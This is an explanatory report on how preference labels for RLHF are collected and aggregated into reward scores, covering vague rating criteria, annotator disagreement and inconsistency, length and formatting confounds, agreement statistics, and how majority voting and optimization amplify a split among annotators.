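# Vague rating criteria and hidden confounds in human preference labels

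## How preference labels are collected and turned into a reward

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. Companies that build chat models collect tens of thousands of these labels, sometimes millions, and train on them after a model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in three parts: people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chat model so that the second model scores its answers highly. In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3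 and produced InstructGPT. Later developers largely followed its training procedure.

Preference labels are used because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. But the labels are hard to interpret, partly because people asked to pick the more "helpful" answer do not all mean the same thing by the word. Their choices also correlate with visible features of an answer, such as its length, and a model trained on the labels can learn to score those features as if they were quality.

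### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a model produces two answers to the prompt "Was 1900 a leap year?" Answer A is correct and two sentences long: 1900 was not a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Answer B is 250 words long, with a bold heading and a bulleted history of the calendar. It looks better than A, but its firm conclusion, that 1900 was a leap year because it is divisible by four, is wrong.

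An annotator reads both answers and compares them using a set of instructions. The instructions name a criterion, the quality to judge, such as helpfulness or accuracy. They may also contain a rubric, which spells out what meets the criterion, often as a list of checkable items ("gives the correct rule for century years"). If the instructions don't define the criterion, each annotator applies their own meaning, called an implicit standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable.

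Three people judge the leap-year pair for helpfulness, with no rubric. The first takes "helpful" to mean correct, checks the rule, and picks A. The second takes it to mean that the reader learns more. She notices the mistake in B but still picks it because it includes the history. The third agrees with the first that "helpful" means correct, but he doesn't check the rule. He picks B because it looks researched and is confidently worded.

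The second annotator disagreed with the first because of an implicit standard. The third responded to surface traits, which are features anyone can see without checking the content, such as length, lists, bold text or an assertive tone. A confound, as used here, is a surface trait that correlates with preference labels and can be mistaken for the quality they are meant to measure (the word also has stricter causal senses). The two annotators who picked B had quite different reasons, but their labels are identical, each recording the same prompt with B chosen and A rejected.

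Real projects record more than this, but discard most of the extra information before training. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, yielding 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted. They prioritized helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models. In its early work on Claude, Anthropic had annotators mark the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale. Lambert writes that Anthropic then reduced each answer to a plain choice for training. Meta used the strength of preference in Llama 2, training for a larger gap in score where the preference was strong. According to *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject, Meta dropped the idea in Llama 3 after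 seeing little benefit at scale.

Annotator disagreement and indecision tend to disappear from the data at the same stage. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) complain in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that most major public datasets have one annotator per pair or merge several opinions into one label. MultiPref is an exception, with four human labels for every pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. To imitate typical RLHF collection, *ResponseRank* (2025) used one randomly chosen MultiPref label per pair and discarded the other three. It also discarded ties, which made up about 26% of the labels.

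### From choices to scores

The next step turns a pile of choices into a number for each answer. The tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. The chosen answer may also be bad, if the other one is worse.

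A reward model supplies these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. They then fit it to the labels by minimising −log P(chosen answer preferred), averaged over all pairs. Suppose the reward model scores B one point above A. If the annotator chose B, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly to close or reverse the gap. If a hundred people judged the pair and 73 picked B, the best-fitting lead for B would be almost exactly one point. Most pairs have only one label, though, so the reward model has to score an answer by whatever features it shares with the chosen and rejected answers in other pairs.

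Confounds enter the reward model during fitting, because the fit uses only the annotators' choices and not their reasons. If longer answers win more often across the dataset, giving them higher scores lowers the loss equally whether the annotators wanted the detail or failed to check it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness and honesty among the things that end up in the single reward score, along with tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the rating interface.

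Reward models are also only moderately accurate at predicting which response a labeller will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the held-out group. Disagreement between labellers may explain much of the error, since they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

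### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage the language model in training, called the policy, answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. On its own this would go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only for answers resembling the ones it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

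average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Sometimes it does part of the annotators' work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF study, people judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

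A simpler way to use the score is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The language model itself doesn't change. If the reward model favours length, the answer it picks from sixteen candidates will tend to be long. Developers can also train the language model to imitate the selected answers, a method known as rejection sampling.

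Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimal policy for the penalised objective above, then rearranges the solution to express the score in terms of the policy. The score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the policy, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. DPO simplifies training, but it still fits the same formula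 to the same choices, so if raters habitually prefer long answers, the policy learns that preference directly.

### Measuring agreement

The plainest check on a set of labels is to have two annotators judge the same pairs and count how often they match. This is raw agreement, and it flatters them, because two people tossing coins would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

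kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each picks the first answer half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose one answer in every pair comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, and each annotator picks the strong model's answer 80% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa for the same 80 matches falls to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

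Percentage agreement and kappa can rank pairs of judges in opposite orders. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's authors labeled 50 comparisons for helpfulness and agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.58. Two language models judging a larger set of comparisons agreed on 84%, but with a kappa of 0.44. On summaries, the same two people agreed on 60%, with a kappa of 0.21, which is not much better than chance.

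Older papers often report only raw agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% that Anthropic's researchers reported for their helpfulness data in 2022 corresponds to about 0.26.

Neither the agreement rate nor kappa measures whether the annotators are right. Two annotators who both choose the longer answer will agree on most pairs, and if the longer answer appears first about half the time, their kappa will also be high.

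### Who did the labelling

In many preference datasets, a language model is instructed to compare or grade answers in place of a human annotator. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge. A dataset's name rarely shows who or what labelled it, and this is even harder to tell when several datasets are mixed. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) breaks down one public training mix, the RLHFlow dataset, which has roughly 796,000 samples. GPT-4 labelled about 45% of them, paid workers and experts labelled about 23%, and votes by Reddit users account for another 12%. Most of the remaining fifth consists of reasoning problems. A reward model trained on this mix learns a blend of human choices and GPT-4's.

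The same prompts and answers can also circulate with two sets of labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used an LLM judge to relabel 155,577 pairs that visitors to the website Arena had voted on, creating a synthetic version of the data. A claim that "preferences favour long answers" could be true of one version and false of the other, so it means little unless the reader knows whether paid workers, experts, volunteer voters or a model chose the preferred answers.

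Cost explains much of the shift to model labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimated the cost of a human-labelled sample at about $1.30, based on what crowdworkers cost in an earlier project. They put a synthetic sample at one or two cents, including the cost of writing the conversation. At every budget where they tried both, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. However, an LLM also judged the trained models, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test what people would prefer.

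Developers still collect human labels in 2026, mostly out of public view. They buy labels from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early material thrown away. Developers want comparisons between answers from recent versions of their own model, because labels on other models' answers transfer less well. They also collect preferences from ordinary users by showing two answers side by side in the product or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. How much the newest models depend on human labels rather than model-generated ones is unknown.

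AI companies publish very little about how they collect preference labels and turn them into a reward. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that only Anthropic's early project had released its preference data. After the first generation of models, the companies published less about annotators and their instructions, or nothing at all. Only the InstructGPT team had shared its full labelling instructions, and OpenAI later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it himself. The largest recent releases of human preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets. Outside researchers studying preference labels therefore rely on a handful of open datasets, and Chalkidis notes that nobody outside the companies can tell how closely these resemble the data used to train the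 commercial models.

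## How a vague criterion becomes several standards

Early RLHF projects differed widely in how much guidance they gave annotators, and therefore in how much they left to each person's implicit standard.

### The instructions annotators received

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied set of judgments would be about as useful as a smaller set they had checked more carefully.

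Roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not select them by the quality of their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The researchers and crowdworkers made the same choice on 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons, a rate the researchers called poor.

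For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues supervised their annotators much more closely, training them, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering questions in a shared chat room. Annotators skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Even so, an early question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" required too much speculation about how somebody might use the answer. The researchers replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group, or contained sexual or violent content.

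InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% was almost ten points above Anthropic's. We can't credit the instructions with the whole gap, because Anthropic compared researchers with crowdworkers, while OpenAI compared annotators with each other, and the prompts and answers also differed. A second group of annotators, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed even more often (77.3%).

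Some recent guidelines are far more detailed. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences between long research reports from 16 annotators with at least a master's degree. The researchers defined four things for them to consider: alignment with what the user asked, usefulness, completeness and coherence. Each definition included good and bad signs, such as padding, which counted against usefulness. Before starting, annotators had to match at least 80% of the researchers' own labels on 20 practice pairs. They then read both reports in full, ideally spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and wrote down the main reason for their choice. The researchers also warned them not to reward length, heavy formatting or many citations for their own sake.

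Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. The 71.4% is slightly lower than InstructGPT's figure despite the much stricter procedure, but Lv and colleagues had made the task hard by keeping only the best two reports for each question.

They also deliberately left some room for disagreement by setting no weights for the four dimensions, because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. The guideline ranked the dimensions for cases where they conflicted, with alignment first and coherence last, but only as a tie-breaker in an overall judgment. Two annotators could therefore agree on what "completeness" meant and still disagree about whether a much more complete report should beat one that was slightly better aligned.

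Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how accurately a model could predict their labels. The true limit is probably higher, because each final label is a majority vote. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular report. Two annotators will then agree on 68% of pairs, but a model that always picks the more popular report will match the majority vote of three annotators about 90% of the time.

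### Consistent answers to different questions

Psychologists who design tests distinguish the construct they want to measure from the indicator, the question or task they use to measure it. Measurement invariance holds when the indicator works the same way for everyone. If some groups understand the question differently, invariance fails, and averaging the answers mixes measurements of different things. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this happens when annotators interpret "helpful" differently.

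Suppose a user writes that she has just failed her driving test for the third time. One answer lists the faults that examiners record most often. The other sympathises and suggests taking a week off before booking again. An annotator who equates helpfulness with information picks the list, one who equates it with support picks the sympathetic answer, and both would choose the same way a month later. Over 100 varied pairs, each annotator might repeat every choice while the two agree with each other on only 60, which gives a kappa between them of 0.20 if chance agreement is 50%.

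A repeat test can't detect this problem, because it measures only whether annotators keep to their own standard, and both of these annotators do. Rewording the question or swapping the order of the answers has the same limitation, so an annotator can pass all three checks while consistently measuring the wrong construct.

Ghafouri and colleagues name several methods that can detect when groups of annotators interpret a criterion differently. One is differential item functioning analysis, which is common in educational testing. Examiners compare two groups of pupils with the same overall scores and look for questions that one group gets wrong more often. Such a question probably measures something besides the intended skill. With preference labels, researchers could compare groups of annotators who make similar choices on most pairs and look for a type of pair, such as requests for emotional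 support, on which the groups disagree. Another method is factor analysis across groups, which examines which ratings rise and fall together. If helpfulness ratings track accuracy ratings in one group and warmth ratings in another, the two groups probably mean different things by "helpfulness".

Both methods require records of who labelled what, several items of each kind, and some idea of which groups to compare. They could miss differences in interpretation that do not match those groups. Neither is much use on datasets with a single anonymous label per pair.

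Interviews are more direct, because a researcher can go through some pairs with an annotator and ask what made one answer more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators, as part of a set of checks that would add at least 50% to the cost of annotation. The written reasons that Lv and colleagues collected could serve a similar purpose more cheaply, although they used them only for auditing. Interviews can still miss the real reason for a choice. An annotator who chose the wrong leap-year answer because it looked well researched would probably say he thought it was correct, and he might not know that the layout had persuaded him.

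Ghafouri and colleagues did not apply any of these methods to preference labels. Their argument rests on an invented example and research in other fields, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by examining the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, who chose an answer or called a tie and marked whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored the two answers separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant. They used the full HelpSteer2 set because the original public release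 left out samples with high disagreement.

The researchers counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises wide disagreements more heavily than narrow ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

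Part of the gap between 39% and 24% may exist because more annotators means more chances for someone to disagree. If each annotator has a 10% chance of picking the less popular answer, three annotators will split on 27% of pairs and four on 34%. HelpSteer2 has the higher kappa but also the larger share of direct conflicts, so annotators don't clearly agree more in either dataset.

The researchers read 100 randomly chosen divergent pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the disagreements. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

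| Cause | What the annotators may be divided over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | What the user was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
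| Safety | Declining on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Declining because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Longer answers can win on average even though individuals disagree about how much detail they want.

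When a prompt is underspecified, even a better definition of "helpful" would not settle which answer should win, because it isn't clear what the user wanted. For example, given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the server in the first person as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a database prompt and asked what to do next.

These percentages are rough. With a sample of 100 pairs, a true share of 40% could easily show up as 30% or 50%. Three of the researchers also coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes, and they disagreed fairly often, with a kappa just under 0.6.

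Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of them. But they inferred these causes from the text of the answers and did not interview the annotators. The necklace pair looks like a disagreement about verbosity whether the people who chose the long answer valued the detail or only skimmed it. The category of errors is ambiguous too, because one annotator may miss a mistake that another catches, or both may notice it but disagree about how much it matters. Despite these disagreements, standard reward models score divided pairs about as decisively as agreed ones.

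### Annotators who disagree with themselves

People also change their minds, and a single label from each annotator can't show whether a disagreement comes from unstable answers or a settled difference in standards. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow several concepts from survey research to describe this instability. A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no real opinion. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question at different times were often only weakly related. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, based on whatever seems important at that moment, so a change of wording or occasion can produce a different choice.

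They looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored replies from chat models. They searched for pairs of near-duplicate exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. Of 683 near-duplicate pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. This may overstate how inconsistently people scored, because 135 of those 136 pairs had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different replies.

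Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. In an appendix, they describe a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. If they matched those pairs on prompts alone, many of the inconsistencies would be different scores for quite different replies.

Their closer analysis avoids this problem by keeping only cases where the prompt, reply and model were identical. They selected 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the analysis can't show how often people are inconsistent. They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave a neutral reply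 about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases seemed to involve confusion or careless reading, including a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The last case looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

This classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They asked whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content, and treated a "no" as evidence of a non-attitude. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but their method made this outcome likely.

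PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, tests the effect of wording using seven pairs of similar prompts from its dataset. The test has 673 observations from 100 annotators, each observation being one person's ratings of both prompts in a pair. The paper treats three pairs as equivalent in meaning, and in 16.7% of observations on these pairs the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. It treats one prompt as more harmful in each of the other four pairs, and in 7.9% of observations on those pairs the annotator rated the other prompt higher by more than 15 points. The paper also reports a higher overall rate of inconsistency, 35.7%, but this counts any gap of 15 points or more, even on the pairs where a gap was expected.

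One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of these decisions are debatable. Two prompts about tampering with a nuclear reactor received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators may have seen more malice in the first, which mentioned ignoring alarms. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app are better evidence of instability because their average ratings were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

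Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall verdict. For each annotator, they measured how much ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. Annotators with below-median variation rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the high-variation annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from harm ratings of prompts, not choices between answers, and the measure of inconsistency doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who sees a large difference in harm between two privacy questions will therefore seem inconsistent, but may be more discerning.

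In the supporting simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure or compare them with results from a random half.

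*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a simpler repeat test, this time with choices between answers. Participants compared two answers to each of several questions from their own ChatGPT history, and one of the two answers drew on personal information about them. Their instructions were to give their overall preference. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

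These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted, yet they did not repeat about a third of their choices. The test is small, though, and the scale included "about the same", so some of the changes may be moves to a tie rather than reversals.

The 68% falls within the range that other projects report for agreement between different people. If all annotators have the same standard but apply it inconsistently, two of them will agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices. Disagreement between people is therefore evidence of different standards only if people agree with themselves more often than with each other. It would be strong evidence if, for example, they repeated 95% of their own choices but agreed with each other on only 68%. Checking this requires repeat labels from the same people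 as well as labels from several people, ideally on the same pairs, and none of these studies reports both.

### Carelessness, taste or unclear instructions

Low agreement alone doesn't show what needs fixing. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. They identified five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. They argue that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different changes to the process.

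Suppose two annotators choose the 356-word answer about necklaces and two choose the 53-word one. If the first two were careless, they should also do badly on pairs with a known correct answer, work unusually fast and often change their choices when they see the same pairs again. If they like detail, they should make the same choice again and prefer detailed answers to similar questions. If the instructions were unclear, they might be just as consistent, but adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "prefer a quick recommendation to a full explanation", should lead all four to choose the same answer.

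Carelessness seems to be only part of the explanation. Lv and colleagues trained their experts, planted check pairs in every batch and flagged anyone who finished a pair in under three minutes. Two experts still disagreed 29% of the time. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation but only 0.348 for the arts. Differences in taste would more readily explain that variation than differences in effort.

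Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Education, politics, age and other personal characteristics barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but may miss those who read quickly and trust whatever looks convincing. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers who had interesting conversations, and these workers still chose answers with dead links.

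Taste and unclear instructions are harder to separate as causes of disagreement. A developer might train models for different users if annotators have different values, but should rewrite the question if they have only understood it differently. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend small pilot studies in which researchers examine each disagreement and ask whether the task design, the guidelines or personal judgment caused it. They place tasks on a scale from things anyone can observe, such as a document's word count, where disagreement is just error, to judgments that depend on people's beliefs and experience, where disagreement is worth keeping. In the middle are categories that guidelines can define fairly well, with some ambiguous cases.

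Choosing the more helpful response can involve everything from questions with one correct answer, such as whether 1900 was a leap year, to questions without one, such as how much sympathy to offer someone who failed a driving test. A single helpfulness label combines both kinds of judgment.

An experiment could separate the explanations more reliably. It would randomly give some annotators a bare criterion and others a defined one, have both groups judge the same pairs, and repeat some pairs later. If the definition made annotators agree more with each other but no more with their own earlier judgments, unclear instructions would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If annotators still disagreed with each other but judged repeated pairs consistently, they would probably have different tastes, or the definition would have missed the point in dispute. If annotators in both groups often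 changed their judgments on repeated pairs, that would suggest carelessness or preferences that were never settled. Giving some annotators more time could help distinguish these two causes.

Higher agreement would not by itself show that the new definition was good. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by their level of violence. The coding scheme produced high agreement, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Annotators using a strict definition of helpfulness could similarly agree on answers that users don't want. To check for this, researchers would need to compare the labels with the choices of the people who wrote the prompts.

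## What happens when different standards are pooled into one score

Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's labels, so a single score combines annotators' different implicit standards. Suppose 55% of annotators take "helpful" to mean complete and 45% take it to mean quick to use. They compare a long answer that covers every case with a short one that covers the usual case, and nothing in the prompt shows which the user wanted. If each pair gets one label from a random annotator, the long answer wins 55% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry score then gives it a small lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which accurately describes the split.

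Majority voting exaggerates the long answer's lead. If three annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the long answer wins 57% of the time. With 101 annotators it wins 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it wins 99.9%, which corresponds to a score lead of about 7. The labels then look almost unanimous, even though the annotators are as divided as before.

Optimization exaggerates the lead again. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(score gap / β). If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 makes the policy choose the long answer 88% of the time. The larger gap from three-person majorities raises this to 95%. Best-of-n selection has no such penalty, so it picks the long answer whenever both are among the candidates, and the 45% who wanted a quick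 answer get the one they like less.

### What comparisons can recover

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives mathematically what a reward model learns from annotators who disagree. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context could be the annotator's identity, a lapse of attention or the meaning the annotator gave to "helpful". The reward model must give each answer one score, so it has to combine the choices made under all these conditions.

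They prove that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

Borda count of A = the average, over the other answers, of the probability that annotators prefer A

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers and a reward model that can give any answer any score. When the model fits the data best, each answer's predicted total wins against all other answers match its actual total, apart from a small correction if the developer penalises large scores. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score than one with fewer.

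This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, or how much an answer is worth to people on average. Suppose two annotators slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 to each of them, while B is worth 0. A third strongly prefers B, which is worth 10 to him, while A is worth 0. A wins two of the three comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.67 against 0.33 for B, and it gets the higher score. But A's average utility is 0.67, while B's is 3.33.

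The labels would be identical whether the third annotator valued B at 1 or at 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Their example is an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

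With only two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. Adding a third can change the order of the first two. Suppose the annotators also see a one-line answer. Those who want completeness rank the answers long, short, one-line, while those who want speed rank them short, one-line, long.

| Answer | Beats long | Beats short | Beats one-line | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
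| Short | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| One-line | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The short answer now gets the highest score, even though 55% of annotators still prefer the long one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the result depends on which other answers happened to be in the comparisons.

Borda counts can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer the one-line answer to the short one, the short answer would fall to 45% and the long answer would rank first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence a product might. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from voting theory and don't report anyone acting on it.

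Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, as a tired annotator's occasional slips might roughly do. Differences in standards aren't random in this way, because they systematically raise the value of long answers for one group of annotators and lower it for another.

Average utility may not be the better target, though. In a Borda count, each annotator contributes the share of answers they would rank below a given one, so nobody can contribute more than 1 however strongly they feel. This cap works against the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding every answer. Developers who want average utility could ask for numerical ratings and fit the reward model to those. But one person's 10 would then have to mean the same as another's, which is doubtful if the annotators disagree about what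 they are rating.

### Reward models trained on divided pairs

Real datasets are far from the conditions of the proof. Most prompts have only one pair of answers, and the reward model must predict people's judgments of that pair from data on other prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this practical case with the individual annotators' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label separately. They then measured each reward model's confidence on held-out pairs, defined as the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher.

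| Annotators' labels | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, individual | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Mostly ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Divided | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about pairs where annotators disagreed than pairs where they agreed. It was most confident where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, although that group contained only 74 pairs.

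Training on individual labels made the reward model less confident about everything, but on MultiPref it still barely distinguished pairs that annotators agreed on from pairs that divided them. In theory it could have done better, since Bradley–Terry can represent a 55–45 split with a small reward gap and near-unanimity with a large one. The model apparently couldn't predict from the text which pairs would divide people. Its 0.669 on agreed pairs is much too low, though its 0.663 on divided pairs may be reasonable, since many of them have a three-to-one majority.

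Even a better predictor, if it outputs a single score, would rate two answers nearly the same both when nobody cares which they get and when half the annotators love one answer and half love the other. A developer might let the policy choose freely in the first case but have it ask the user a question in the second.

### Scores with a spread

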